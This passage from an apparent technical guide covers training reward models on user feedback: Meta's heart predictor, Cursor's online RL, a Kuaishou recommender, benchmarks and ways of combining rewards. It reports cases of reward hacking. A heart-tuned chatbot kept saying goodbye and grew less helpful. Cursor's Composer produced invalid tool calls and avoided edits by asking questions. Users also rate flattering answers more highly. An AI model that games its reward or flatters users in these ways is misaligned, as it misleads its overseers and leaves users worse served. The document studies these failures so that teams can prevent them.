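Here *Y\** is 1 if the user is satisfied, *T* is 1 if the user is disposed to act on it, and *Y* is 1 if the team sees a copy. Only one of the four possible combinations leaves a trace:

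| | Disposed to copy | Not disposed to copy |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied | Copies the response | Silent |
| Dissatisfied | Silent | Silent |

If a share *p* of users are satisfied and a share *t* are disposed to act, and the two are independent, the chance that a silent user was satisfied is

$$P(\text{satisfied} \mid \text{silent}) = \frac{p(1-t)}{1-pt}$$

Suppose 80% of users are satisfied. People often copy factual answers, so *t*, the share of satisfied users who copy the answer, might be 60% for these, and 62% of silent users would be satisfied. In casual conversation *t* might be 5%, and 79% of silent users would be satisfied, so silence is almost no evidence of dissatisfaction. A reward model that treats every silence as a failure would learn to mark down good answers, especially the kinds people seldom copy.

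Wang and colleagues train two predictors together, one for satisfaction and one for the tendency to act, and divide each silent example among the possible groups in proportion to their estimated probabilities. They prove that the result is unbiased if those probabilities are correct, but this condition is hard to meet. A copy rate of 5%, for example, could mean that all users are satisfied and 5% of them copy, or that only 5% are satisfied and all of those copy. The experiments used public datasets with known ratings, some of which the researchers hid by a simulated rule, so they do not show how well the method works on real product logs. A team that tries it should have annotators label a few hundred silent conversations as a check.

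The product formula also shows one way to game a signal. The policy can raise *Y* by satisfying more users or by making satisfied users more likely to act. Suppose 80% of the furniture company's customers are satisfied and 2% of those tap thumbs-up, which gives a rate of 1.6%. If the policy learns to end each reply by asking for a rating, and 4% of satisfied customers now tap, the rate doubles to 3.2% even though the answers are no better.

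### Meta's reward model for hearts

Han and colleagues built a training set of a million examples from live traffic. Each contained up to ten turns of conversation, the latest prompt, the response, and a label for whether the user gave the response a heart. In a random sample of that size, only about 1,000 responses would have hearts, so they raised the share of responses with hearts to 10%. They trained an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 to estimate the probability that a user would give a response a heart.

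Each of these labels applies to a single response, whereas the usual reward model learns from two responses to the same prompt. To measure the effect on accuracy, the researchers took a public set of preference pairs and kept one response from each pair, labelled good or bad. A reward model trained on these single responses was about 3% less accurate at picking the preferred response than one trained on whole pairs, and the gap narrowed with more data.

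Han and colleagues tested the heart model on 5,000 conversations from after the training period. When it compared a response that a user had hearted with one that had no heart, it scored the hearted one higher 85% of the time. It was poor at telling true answers from false ones, and they concluded that it was probably useful only for tone and style. It also tended to mark down proper refusals, because users rarely reward them. Filtering the training data for safety barely reduced this bias, so the team used a separate safety reward to counteract it.

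Next the researchers checked whether the scores predicted live behaviour. They scored ten earlier versions of the chatbot on a fixed set of 10,000 prompts and compared the averages with the changes in the rate of heart reactions recorded in A/B tests. The correlation was 0.95. With only ten versions, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.80 to 0.99, which is still strong. But the developers had not tuned any of the ten for hearts. The correlation therefore supports using the reward model to screen versions that changed for other reasons, but provides little evidence of how users would react to a policy trained to score well on it.

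### Correcting for upsampling

A model trained on data with 10% positives gives probabilities that are much too high for live traffic, where the share is 0.1%. If the team sampled at random within the positives and within the negatives, the change multiplied the odds of a heart by the same factor for every kind of response. The team can undo it:

$$\frac{p_{\text{live}}}{1-p_{\text{live}}} = \frac{p_{\text{train}}}{1-p_{\text{train}}} \times \frac{0.001/0.999}{0.1/0.9}$$

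The last fraction is about 0.009. A predicted probability of 50% has odds of 1, so the live odds are 0.009 and the live probability is about 0.9%.

| Model's prediction | Probability in live traffic |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 0.9% |
| 90% | 7.5% |
| 99% | 47% |

The correction doesn't change the order of responses, so a team that only ranks responses can skip it. It matters when the team compares predictions with a live rate or adds them to another reward. On the training scale, going from 10% to 50% and going from 50% to 90% are both increases of 40 percentage points. In live traffic, the first adds 0.8 percentage points and the second adds 6.6. The team should also convert each prediction before averaging. Converting predictions of 1% and 50% and then averaging them gives 0.45%, while averaging them first and then converting gives 0.31%.

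### What tuning for hearts did to the chatbot

The researchers then tuned three variants of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model against separate rewards for helpfulness, safety and hearts. Helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3 in all three. Hearts had a weight of 0 in the baseline, 0.1 in the moderate variant and 0.3 in the aggressive one. For each prompt, the policy wrote four responses, and training used the highest-scoring one, with a KL penalty. Each run took one to two days on 256 H100 graphics processors.

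Each variant then answered at least a million prompts from randomly assigned users:

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in heart rate | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The gains are small in absolute terms. Per million messages, about 1,000 received a heart in the baseline, 1,097 in the moderate variant and 1,280 in the aggressive one. The significance calculation treats every prompt as independent, although one user may send many, so the moderate result (p = 0.034) is less certain than it looks.

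Han and colleagues describe the loss of helpfulness as 4% for the moderate variant and 16% for the aggressive one. Those percentages have no fixed meaning, because the zero point of a reward model's scores is arbitrary. The differences between scores are more informative. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the 0.25-point gap between the baseline and the aggressive variant implies that annotators would prefer the baseline's response about 56% of the time, compared with about 52% for the moderate variant.

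Users saw a more cheerful chatbot that used more exclamation marks, but response length hardly changed. Hearts rose most in role-playing, relationship support and casual chat. The two tuned variants also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline and tended to end conversations. In one example, a user says only hello, and the model replies that it was nice chatting and wishes them a wonderful day. When a user typed gibberish, the aggressive variant said goodbye turn after turn.

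The training data caused this. People often give a heart when they end a conversation that went well, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive one. The reward model learned that farewells and hearts go together, but it had no way to learn that user satisfaction led to both. Tuning therefore increased farewells without making users more satisfied.

The farewells account for only a little of the gain in hearts. If they doubled the chance of a heart, raising their share from 0.72% to 2.8% would increase the heart rate by about 2%, compared with the 28% increase that Meta measured. Most of the rest probably comes from the change of tone, and it is harder to say whether that is an exploit or an improvement. A lonely user may value the warmth, but someone asking for a tax deadline gets a more enthusiastic and less useful answer.

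The researchers limited the problem by trying several weights and choosing the moderate variant as the best balance. They found no visible reward hacking in it, although its rate of "bye" had almost tripled. They also suggested rewarding hearts only for responses that already score high on helpfulness, but did not test this. It would allow a farewell where the user expects one.

*CharacterFlywheel*, a 2026 account of 15 versions of a Meta model for social chat, is more cautious. It treats models of user signals as unsuitable targets for reinforcement learning and uses them only for ranking. It lists four biases in user feedback: it arrives late, it is skewed towards the ends of conversations, its positive and negative labels are unbalanced, and it reflects the context as well as the response. Using these models only for ranking is the safer choice for the furniture company. If a model of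 thumbs-up ratings only helps to compare two candidate versions, an error in it affects that one decision rather than shaping every reply.

### Training on the signal directly at Cursor

Cursor instead used its users' behaviour as the reward. Its owner, SpaceX, had renamed the product Grok Build by early December 2026, as Smith (2026) reported in *SpaceX Renames Cursor Grok Build, and Agents Did the Heavy Lifting*. The published accounts use the old name.

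The company began with Tab, its autocomplete feature, which handles over 400 million requests a day. Each time a programmer types or moves the cursor, the model may suggest an edit, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. Wrong suggestions are distracting, so the model also has to learn when to show nothing. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, illustrate the reward with three numbers: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for none. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

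$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance has an average reward of 0.15, and one with a 10% chance has an average reward of −0.15. The best policy therefore shows a suggestion only when its chance of acceptance is above 25%. A team can set a different threshold *c* by giving a reward of 1 − *c* for an acceptance and −*c* for a rejection. Cursor's real reward is more complicated and takes the size of the suggestion into account.

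Cursor's team considered training a separate model to predict how likely users were to accept each suggestion and hide those with a low chance. GitHub Copilot, a rival product, had used such a filter in 2022, with 11 inputs and a cut-off at a 15% predicted chance of acceptance. Cursor preferred to change the model that writes the suggestions, because it already represents the code in far more detail than a small filter could.

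The training method, a policy gradient, raises the probability of suggestions that earned a positive reward and lowers the probability of the others. The gradient estimate is correct only for suggestions from the current version of the model, so after every update the company has to deploy the new version and collect new reactions, which takes 1.5 to 2 hours.

The resulting model makes 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accept them at a 28% higher rate. Multiplying 0.79 by 1.28 gives 1.01, so programmers accept about as many suggestions as before and reject fewer. If the old acceptance rate was 30%, rejections fell by about 30%. A team that reported only the acceptance rate could not tell this outcome from one in which the model had stopped attempting anything difficult.

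Cursor later applied the method to Composer, a model that carries out whole programming tasks by reading files, editing code and running commands. Most of Composer's reinforcement learning still uses simulated sessions. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes rewards for correct and concise code, along with extra penalties for behaviour such as creating to-do items and leaving them unfinished. Cursor also uses live training because simulations reproduce the programmer poorly, even though they can reproduce the programmer's computer well.

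Each cycle of live training can take as little as five hours and uses billions of tokens (the word fragments that models process) from sessions with the current version. Short cycles keep the data on-policy, and large batches average out the noise in individual reactions. Jackson and colleagues report an A/B test in which Composer's edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and latency fell by 10.3%. They give no sample sizes or confidence intervals. Part of the fall in dissatisfied messages may come from faster responses rather than better ones.

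They also describe two exploits. Composer sometimes produced invalid tool calls, commands that the editor could not run, and the team at first discarded those examples. On tasks that Composer was likely to fail, valid attempts earned negative rewards, so training made them less likely. Because probabilities must sum to one, invalid calls, which earned no penalty, became more likely, and Composer began to produce them on hard tasks. The team fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

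In the other exploit, Composer asked clarifying questions to avoid risky edits. Part of the reward depended on the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it had not written. When an edit was risky, asking a question therefore had a higher expected reward, and the same was true on the next turn. The editing rate fell sharply until the team noticed the trend and changed the reward.

Both exploits come from an outcome that scored zero. Zero is the right reward for doing nothing in autocomplete, because the programmer just keeps typing, but a programmer who has asked for a finished change loses time when the model does nothing. Before training, a team should list every way a session can end without a reward, including timeouts, errors and transfers to a person, and decide how much to penalise each one. If the furniture company excludes conversations that the assistant hands over to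 staff, its policy will learn to hand over the angry customers.

Longer tasks make this kind of training harder. An agent that works in the background may get feedback from its user only every few hours. That feedback is clearer, because the user is judging a complete result, but it is harder to assign to particular steps. Cursor explains in its notes on Composer 2.5, a later model, that a session can span hundreds of thousands of tokens, and one reward at the end gives little indication of which step led to it.

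### Both methods in a video recommender

Direct comparisons of the two methods are rare, but the *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) provides one from Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform with 400 million daily users. The result transfers only loosely to a language product, because OneRec-V2 chooses existing videos rather than writing text, and its users produce a signal with every video they watch.

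The direct reward comes mainly from viewing time. Long videos naturally collect more of it, so the system compares each viewing with the same user's history on videos of similar length. Viewings in the top quarter of a training batch count as +1, a tap on "dislike" as −1, and the system drops everything else. The reward model in the comparison combines several goals, including likes and comments. These are the changes relative to the previous system on Kuaishou's main app:

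| | Reward model | Direct feedback | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time in the app | +0.27% | +0.30% | +0.28% |
| Likes | +6.6% | +2.4% | +7.0% |
| Comments | +15.5% | +0.9% | +8.8% |
| Forwards | +12.0% | +0.8% | +5.3% |

Each method mostly improved what its reward measured. Direct feedback did slightly better on time in the app, and the reward model did much better on likes, comments and forwards. But the methods differ in both what they reward and where the reward comes from, so the table cannot show which source is better. All three versions also share a new model design, which accounts for some of the gains.

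The report's own results give reason to doubt its claim that rewards based on user feedback can avoid reward hacking. In an earlier test, the developers trained on users' reactions to videos that the older recommendation system had chosen. Watch time rose by 1.1%, but comments fell by 5% and the number of videos viewed fell by 0.9%, so feedback from real users was not enough on its own. All three measures rose when the developers included on-policy data (reactions to OneRec's own choices), while using about the same amount of data.

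A further test sent all traffic in an experimental group to OneRec-V2. Likes, comments and similar measures rose by 10% to 29%. But views of cold-start videos, which have little or no viewing history, fell by 45% on the main app and 37% on its lighter version. Viewers have no reason to complain about new videos they never saw, and the drop hurts the people who upload videos, whose interests were not included in the reward.

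### Whether real users make exploits easier to catch

Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes reward hacking more likely but harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats just earns a higher score. Real users are trying to get work done and will object, which alerts the team to each exploit. The argument depends, as they acknowledge, on the reward capturing what users want.

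Their own examples give the claim limited support. Users may well have been annoyed in both cases, but their annoyance did not correct the training. With the broken tool calls, the team had discarded the evidence of failure before it could affect the reward. With the clarifying questions, the reward did not account for the user's lost time, and the team found the problem by monitoring the editing rate.

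In *CharacterFlywheel*, the reward model for a social chat model preferred the twelfth version's responses to the previous version's in 70.7% of comparisons on user traffic, an unusually high figure. In the live test, however, engagement per active user fell by 2.9%. Users' behaviour exposed a fault that the reward model had rated as a success, because the developers measured engagement separately from the score they were training on.

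Meta's users, by contrast, gave more hearts to the variant that kept saying goodbye and was less helpful. Users in OpenAI's A/B test also liked the April 2025 ChatGPT update, which the company later withdrew. We can't expect people to report faults they enjoy, the most important of which is flattery.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States to measure how people rate flattering answers (*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, *Science*, 2026). In two of them, participants imagined being someone whom an online community had judged to be in the wrong in a dispute, and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised that person's actions. In the third, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives over eight turns with a model that either took their side or did not.

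Participants rated the flattering answers 9% to 15% higher in quality. They trusted the flattering model more, and their stated likelihood of returning to it was 13% higher. But in the live conversations, those who had talked to the flattering model were also 25% more convinced that they were right and 10% less willing to apologise or make amends. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes. A friendlier or more neutral tone made no significant difference to participants' conviction that they were right or their willingness to make amends, so a team cannot expect to solve the problem by making its policy sound less warm.

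The preference for flattery is moderate, but a reward model can easily learn it from thousands of ratings. Based on the confidence interval for the live conversations, a randomly chosen participant from the flattered group gave a higher quality rating than one from the other group an estimated 59% of the time. The study is limited as evidence about training because participants filled in questionnaires instead of tapping a thumbs-up, and nobody tuned a model on their answers. The experiments also had no neutral condition, so they only compare endorsement with disapproval. Cheng and colleagues report that people often read neutral replies as agreement.

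Real users are therefore useful for catching faults that they notice and dislike before the measurement ends, as they often do with broken code. They are less useful for catching a false promise about a refund, because the customer is pleased at first and doesn't get angry until the following week. A policy updated every five hours could go through more than 30 updates in that week, each one rewarding the promise. The furniture company should give the thumbs-up little weight on questions about refunds, or wait until it knows whether the customer had to write again.

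### Users who leave no feedback, and consent

Some users have little or no influence on the reward. Hearts in Meta's data clustered in companionship, recommendations and personal writing, so someone who checks a fact and leaves barely affects it. Privacy settings exclude other users. According to Cursor's *Data Use & Privacy Overview*, the company does not train on the data of customers who switch on Privacy Mode, but it may store and train on the prompts, code and editor actions of those who leave it off. Firms with confidential code are presumably the most likely to switch it on, so live training adapts the model to the customers who don't.

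Weighting can correct for people who respond rarely. Suppose 70% of the furniture company's conversations arrive by email, but 95% of its ratings come from the app. Each email rating should then count 14 times (0.70 / 0.05) and each app rating 0.32 times (0.30 / 0.95). But only 15 of the 300 ratings a week come from email, so a few unusual customers could swing the weighted result. Weighting can't help with customers who never rate anything, so the company has to pay annotators to judge a sample of their conversations.

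Training on users' behaviour also requires permission. Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, a company needs a legal basis to use personal data, and if that basis is consent, withdrawing it must be as easy as giving it. Han and colleagues analysed Meta's conversations without identifying details, under the platform's terms of service, after an internal board judged the risk minimal. JetBrains, a maker of programming tools, instead asks users to opt in and lets them change their minds at any time, unless their employer has opted in on their behalf.

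Consent is easier to justify when people know they are giving an opinion, as when a customer taps a thumbs-up. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) studies feedback from mouse and eye movements, which people produce without intending to communicate anything. A general clause about improving the service is a poor basis for collecting that kind of data.

Before the furniture company collects its first rating, it should explain beside the thumbs-up button that a rating may send the conversation to staff and into training. It should remove names, addresses and order numbers before anyone labels or trains on the text. It should store each rating with a record of what the customer agreed to and a key for looking it up, so that it can remove the conversation from the training set if the customer withdraws consent. A reward model already trained on that conversation will not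 change until the company retrains it without the conversation.

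## Training, testing and serving the reward model

After discarding the calibration week's data, the furniture company has 5,000 pairs labelled under the 45-day return rule and can train the second version of its reward model. The loss takes a few lines of code, but Lambert notes that preparing the data and running the model are harder. The team also has to decide whether it needs a trained reward model at all, since a judge model with a rubric could do part of the job.

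### The starting model

In a reward model, a small layer called the scoring head replaces the layer that predicts the next token. It turns the language model's internal representation of the last token into one number, the score. If that representation consists of 4,096 numbers, the head multiplies each by a learned weight and adds the results. It uses the last token because language models process text from left to right, so only that position reflects the whole response.

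The starting model's abilities carry over to the reward model. For *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained reward models from several starting models and tested them on the same questions. On mathematics, those built on Qwen 2.5 7B, a model known for its mathematical ability, beat reward models ten times their size. The furniture company's fine-tuned model has already learned from thousands of support replies, so it is a natural starting point.

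Larger reward models score higher on benchmarks, but the gains shrink as size increases. Liu, Zeng and colleagues trained reward models of four sizes from the Qwen3 family. Their average scores on seven benchmarks were 70.9 at 0.6 billion parameters, 75.2 at 1.7 billion, 77.8 at 4 billion and 79.3 at 8 billion. Their 8-billion-parameter model built on Llama 3.1 averaged 85.8, so changing the starting model added 6.5 points, compared with 1.5 for doubling the size from 4 to 8 billion. Since the reward model has to score every response during tuning, the furniture company could train a small and a medium version and keep the small one unless the medium one is clearly more accurate.

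### Data, passes and held-out sets

Malik and colleagues compared two public collections of preference data and found that one helped more with safety and staying on topic, and the other with factual accuracy. Training on both gave the best average score for every starting model. The furniture company could add public pairs to its own 5,000 and check whether accuracy on its own messages improves. It can also reuse old pairs about deliveries and damaged goods, but should relabel or drop those that the new return rule affects.

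Most teams train a reward model for one epoch (one pass over the data) because it can memorise its training pairs. However, eight of the 18 best reward models that Malik and colleagues list from their own training were trained for two epochs, and several that worked well in reinforcement learning were trained for more than one. A team can save a checkpoint after each pass and keep the one that does best on held-out pairs. Liu, Zeng and colleagues chose their checkpoints by accuracy on human-verified labels.

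All the pairs from one ranking share a prompt, and scattering them through the training data makes the reward model overfit to that prompt. Lambert describes the usual fix of putting all pairs from a prompt in the same batch and averaging their losses, so a prompt with nine replies counts no more than one with four.

The team needs three sets of pairs: one for training, a development set for choosing checkpoints and settings, and a test set for the final measurement. It should split them by prompt, so that all replies to the same prompt fall in the same set. Otherwise the reward model may have been trained on a test reply, paired with a different reply. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, split 1,042 questions this way into 417 for training, 104 for development and 521 for testing.

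The team should also hold out the most recent weeks of data for testing, because the reward model will score future messages and a random split measures accuracy only on the period the model trained on. If accuracy is 72% on randomly held-out messages and 67% on the latest two weeks, 67% is the better estimate of accuracy on future messages.

### What RewardBench 2 predicts

RewardBench 2 is a public test of reward models with 1,865 prompts. About 70% of the prompts come from real conversations with chatbots, and the developers chose ones that had not appeared in earlier tests. Five of its six parts cover factual accuracy, precise instructions, mathematics, safety and staying on topic. For each prompt in these parts, the reward model scores four responses and passes if it gives the one correct response the highest score, so random guessing would score about 25%. The sixth part has questions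 with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow.

Malik and colleagues checked whether RewardBench 2 scores predict how useful a reward model is. For best-of-n sampling, they drew 16 responses to each prompt in seven standard tests and had each of 113 reward models pick one. The reward models' average scores correlated at 0.87 with how well their chosen responses did on the tests.

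The benchmark only roughly predicted how well a reward model would work in reinforcement learning. The researchers tuned the same policy with each of 17 reward models. The policy averaged 54.1 on nine tasks before tuning, and a version tuned with DPO on similar data averaged 60.3. Reward models that scored anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 on the benchmark brought the policy to about the DPO level. The benchmark could therefore identify the weakest reward models, but gaps of up to almost 19 points among the others had little effect on the tuned policy.

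Some of the highest-scoring reward models hardly improved the policy. They had started from Llama 3.1 Instruct, while the policy was Tulu 3, which another organisation had tuned from the same base model. Malik and colleagues did not test reward models from other families, because they used only ones that split text into the same tokens as the policy. Results also fell when the reward model was trained on a different kind of prompt from those in the tuning run. The researchers advise teams to copy the training recipe of a leading reward model instead of downloading the model itself.

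A team that still wants to download a reward model should look up current scores, since the paper's ranking covers models from 2025. It should also run the benchmark itself, because published scores for the same model can differ. On RM-Bench, which tests whether a reward model detects small differences in content despite differences in length and formatting, *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) reports 72.1 for one 8-billion-parameter model, and *Patterning in Practice* (2026) reports 64.7 for the same model.

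### Accuracy and the spread of scores

A reward model's accuracy depends only on the order of its scores, but tuning the policy also depends on the distances between them. Suppose one reward model gives three replies scores of 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52, and another gives them −1, 0 and 1. Both rank the replies identically, so they have the same accuracy. A basic policy gradient changes a reply's probability according to how far its score is from the average, so the first reward model hardly changes the policy.

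Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, proved a lower limit on the time *T* that tuning needs to raise the average reward by a given amount:

$$T \;\ge\; C \cdot \text{Var}^{-1/3}$$

Var is the variance of the reward model's scores for the starting policy's responses to the same prompt, averaged over prompts. *C* depends on the policy and the settings. Cutting the variance to an eighth doubles the minimum time. Comparing variances only makes sense between reward models that share a scale, because multiplying every score by ten raises the variance without separating good responses from bad ones any better.

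The researchers then trained five reward models for a policy of 2.8 billion parameters, varying how many of the training pairs came from that policy. They also built one with perfect accuracy by taking the gold reward, itself a strong reward model, and squeezing its scores together. Four of the six show the pattern:

| Reward model | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on a public dataset's responses |
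|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Half from the policy | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| None from the policy | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfect order, squeezed scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The perfectly accurate reward model raised the gold reward much more slowly than less accurate ones. After one epoch of tuning, the gain in gold reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's responses. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. These correlations come from a handful of reward models, one of them built to be extreme, so the exact values mean little. High variance is also an advantage only early in tuning. In longer runs with an inaccurate reward model, the gold reward levelled off sooner and could fall.

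The table also shows why a test set needs responses from the current policy. Of the five reward models, the one trained without pairs from the policy scored best on the public dataset but worst on the responses it would have to score in use.

The furniture company can measure the spread of reward scores before tuning by sampling eight replies to each of 200 messages and scoring them. If scores typically vary by 0.1 among replies to one message but by 1.2 between messages, they mostly reflect what the customer asked, which the policy can't change. Some tuning algorithms divide the score differences among replies to a message by the spread of those scores, which enlarges small differences along with any noise in them.

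The same measurement can show which prompts are worth training on. *Quality Over Clicks* selected prompts for which its policy's suggestions received widely varying scores. The final model produced a full set of acceptable suggestions for 86.1% of test queries, compared with 81.6% when trained on all available prompts.

### Building an in-house test set

A general benchmark can't show whether a reward model fits a particular product. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested reward models on pairs in which one response met a particular user's wishes and the other did not. An 8-billion-parameter model that beats its 1-billion-parameter counterpart by about 20 points on RewardBench 2 led it by only 4 to 5 points on questions about art and society, and trailed it by almost 4 on questions about lifestyle. The best model reached 75.94% in its best subject. The models did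 not see the users' histories, so the results reflect how well general preferences predict individual ones.

The team's own test set has to be large enough to detect the improvements it hopes for. With *n* independent pairs and an accuracy of *p*, the 95% margin of error is about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

At 70% accuracy this gives:

| Test pairs | Margin, in percentage points |
|---|---|
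| 250 | ±5.7 |
| 500 | ±4.0 |
| 1,000 | ±2.8 |
| 4,000 | ±1.4 |
| 10,000 | ±0.9 |

With 1,000 test pairs, a measured accuracy of 70% is consistent with a true accuracy of about 67% to 73%, so a score of 71% for the next reward model is little evidence that it is better. Halving the margin of error takes four times as many labels, and extra labels don't raise the ceiling that annotator disagreement puts on measured accuracy.

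Testing both reward models on the same pairs makes the comparison more precise, because only the pairs on which they disagree help show which model is better. Suppose that, out of 1,000 pairs, only the new model is right on 80 and only the old one is right on 60. The new model leads by 2 percentage points, with a margin of error of ±2.3, so the lead could be due to chance. If the counts are 40 and 20, the lead is still 2 points but the margin is ±1.5, so the improvement is probably real.

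A reward model can have high overall accuracy and still fail on one topic. If a random sample of 1,000 messages contains only 40 refund disputes, the accuracy measured on those disputes has a margin of error of about ±14 points. The furniture company should collect at least 250 extra pairs for each topic where mistakes are expensive. It can report accuracy on these topics separately and weight the topics by their share of traffic when it calculates overall accuracy.

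The reward model needs a separate test for length bias. If annotators preferred the longer reply in 60% of pairs, a program that only counts words would score 60%, which makes a reward model's 70% less impressive. The team can test the model on pairs whose lengths differ by less than a tenth, and on pairs in which the better reply is the shorter one. RM-Bench varies style in a similar way. *Patterning in Practice* reproduces results for a 27-billion-parameter reward model that scored 88.9% on the benchmark's easy pairs, where style favours the better response, but 42.1% on the hard pairs, where style favours the worse response and guessing would score about 50%.

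The test set should also include prompts with several equally good answers. For such prompts, RewardBench 2 checks that every right answer scores above every wrong one, and that the gap between right and wrong is larger than the spread among the right ones. For example, the furniture company might write three correct explanations of how to book a collection and one that gives the wrong deadline. Scores of 1.2, 1.1 and 0.9 for the correct replies and −0.5 for the wrong one pass both checks. Scores of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.4 for the correct replies and 0.1 for the wrong one pass only the first, and tuning would push harder towards the highest-scoring wording than away from the mistake.

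To test whether the reward model detects factual errors, the team can take good replies and change one detail in each, such as the length of the return period. Malik and colleagues made some of their factual questions similarly, by instructing a language model to add subtle errors. A reward model that cannot distinguish a 30-day return period from a 45-day one is not ready for the furniture company, even if its average accuracy is high.

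### A trained scorer or a judge model

A trained reward model produces a score directly, while a judge model writes a verdict, often after some reasoning, and a program turns that verdict into a number. The main differences for a product team are practical:

| | Trained reward model | Judge model with a rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Before first use | Thousands of labelled pairs | A prompt, a rubric and a few hundred labels to check the verdicts |
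| Work per reply | One pass through the model | Often one written verdict for each criterion |
| Correcting a mistake | Collect new pairs and retrain | Edit the rubric or add an example to the prompt |
| What to version | Starting model, training pairs, settings, checkpoint, input format | Prompt, rubric, examples, judge version, sampling settings, aggregation rule |

The judge is much easier to correct. When the return period changes, the furniture company can edit one line of the rubric the same day, while its trained reward model needs new labels. *Quality Over Clicks* describes a judge whose prompt includes real failures from a shopping assistant as examples, and the developers can add new ones as they appear. Since an edit can change verdicts on unrelated replies, the team should rerun the test set after each one.

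The judge is usually slower and more expensive. If the furniture company tunes on 10,000 messages with four replies to each, and the rubric has eight criteria, a judge that checks one criterion at a time has to give 320,000 verdicts.

Xie and colleagues measured the difference with a compromise between the two methods. They took a language model of 1.7 billion parameters, left it unchanged, and trained only a small linear layer on top to estimate the probability that a response met a given criterion. GPT-4o supplied 3,766 training labels for about $2.43. They then used this scorer to tune a policy on science questions, and repeated the run with an 8-billion-parameter judge that wrote its verdicts:

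| | Small trained scorer | Larger judge model |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent judging | 2.33 hours | 24.98 hours |
| Length of the tuning run | 8 h 52 min | 11 h 12 min |
| Policy's rubric score (0.232 before tuning) | 0.643 | 0.594 |

The judge used 10.7 times as much computing time, but its run took only 1.26 times as long, because judging ran in parallel and the run still included generating responses and training the policy on them. A team that looks only at the judge's computing time would overestimate how much faster its runs could become.

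The difference in quality is less certain than the difference in speed. GPT-4o labelled the small scorer's training data and also graded the final policies, which may have favoured the scorer. People preferred the small scorer's policy to the untuned one in 72 of 100 cases, but they did not compare it with the judge's policy. The scorer was also less reliable on unfamiliar material. Its agreement with GPT-4o (macro-F1, where 1 is perfect) fell from 0.835 to 0.741 on responses from other language models.

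Larger versions of the small scorer agreed more closely with GPT-4o but trained worse policies. The policy trained with the 8-billion-parameter version reached only 0.506. Xie and colleagues suggest that this version gave many responses nearly the same high score, which left the algorithm little to learn from. That explanation fits Razin and colleagues' result on variance.

Evidence on which method is more accurate is mixed. Lambert writes that judge models tend to trail trained reward models on benchmarks. But Gemini 3 Flash, a general-purpose model acting as a judge, did best in Ma and colleagues' test. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) concludes that judges often do better on reasoning tasks when both methods use the same base model. Judges can also improve with more computing time, and *RRC* (2026) reports better tuning results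 when the judge spends more time on each verdict.

To version a judge, the team should save its prompt, the model version and the rule that turns verdicts into a score. A provider may replace a hosted model, so the team should request a fixed version and keep a few hundred replies with their old verdicts to check for changes. Scoring rules can differ even when the verdict is the same. If the judge is 60% confident that a reply meets a criterion, one rule awards 0.6 of the weight and another awards all of it. The team should also record how it counts unreadable verdicts. Xie and colleagues tested judges trained to compare pairs of responses, and on science questions the best accuracy was 67.0% among readable verdicts but 48.7% when unreadable ones were counted as errors.

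A team can use both. Liu, Xu and colleagues suggest cheap checks for most responses and more expensive ones where needed. The furniture company could use its reward model to score overall quality, a program to check refund amounts, and a judge to check whether responses follow company rules. A policy can learn to exploit any of these, so the team still needs a gold reward.

### Combining several rewards

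The simplest way to combine rewards is to multiply each by a weight and add the results:

$$r_{\text{total}} = w_1 r_1 + w_2 r_2 + w_3 r_3$$

Adding a reward reduces each existing reward's share of the total weight. Meta had weighted helpfulness at 0.7 and safety at 0.3. It then added hearts at 0.3 without changing the other two weights, which raised the total to 1.3. Helpfulness fell from 70% of the total weight to 54% (0.7 / 1.3), and safety fell from 30% to 23%.

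The larger total can also weaken the KL penalty. If all three rewards favour one reply over another by the same amount, the gap between the replies' combined rewards is 30% larger than before, which has the same effect as lowering β from 0.1 to 0.077. Dividing every weight by 1.3 avoids this.

These percentages describe each reward's influence only if all the scores vary by similar amounts. Suppose the furniture company combines the quality score from its reward model, a check on company policy that gives 0 or 1, and a judge's rating of tone from 1 to 10. Multiplying each weight by the standard deviation of the scores among replies to the same message gives a rough measure of how hard each reward pulls:

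| Reward | Weight | Share of weight | Standard deviation | Weight × deviation | Share of pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | 0.7 | 54% | 1.0 | 0.70 | 49% |
| Company policy | 0.3 | 23% | 0.4 | 0.12 | 8% |
| Tone | 0.3 | 23% | 2.0 | 0.60 | 42% |

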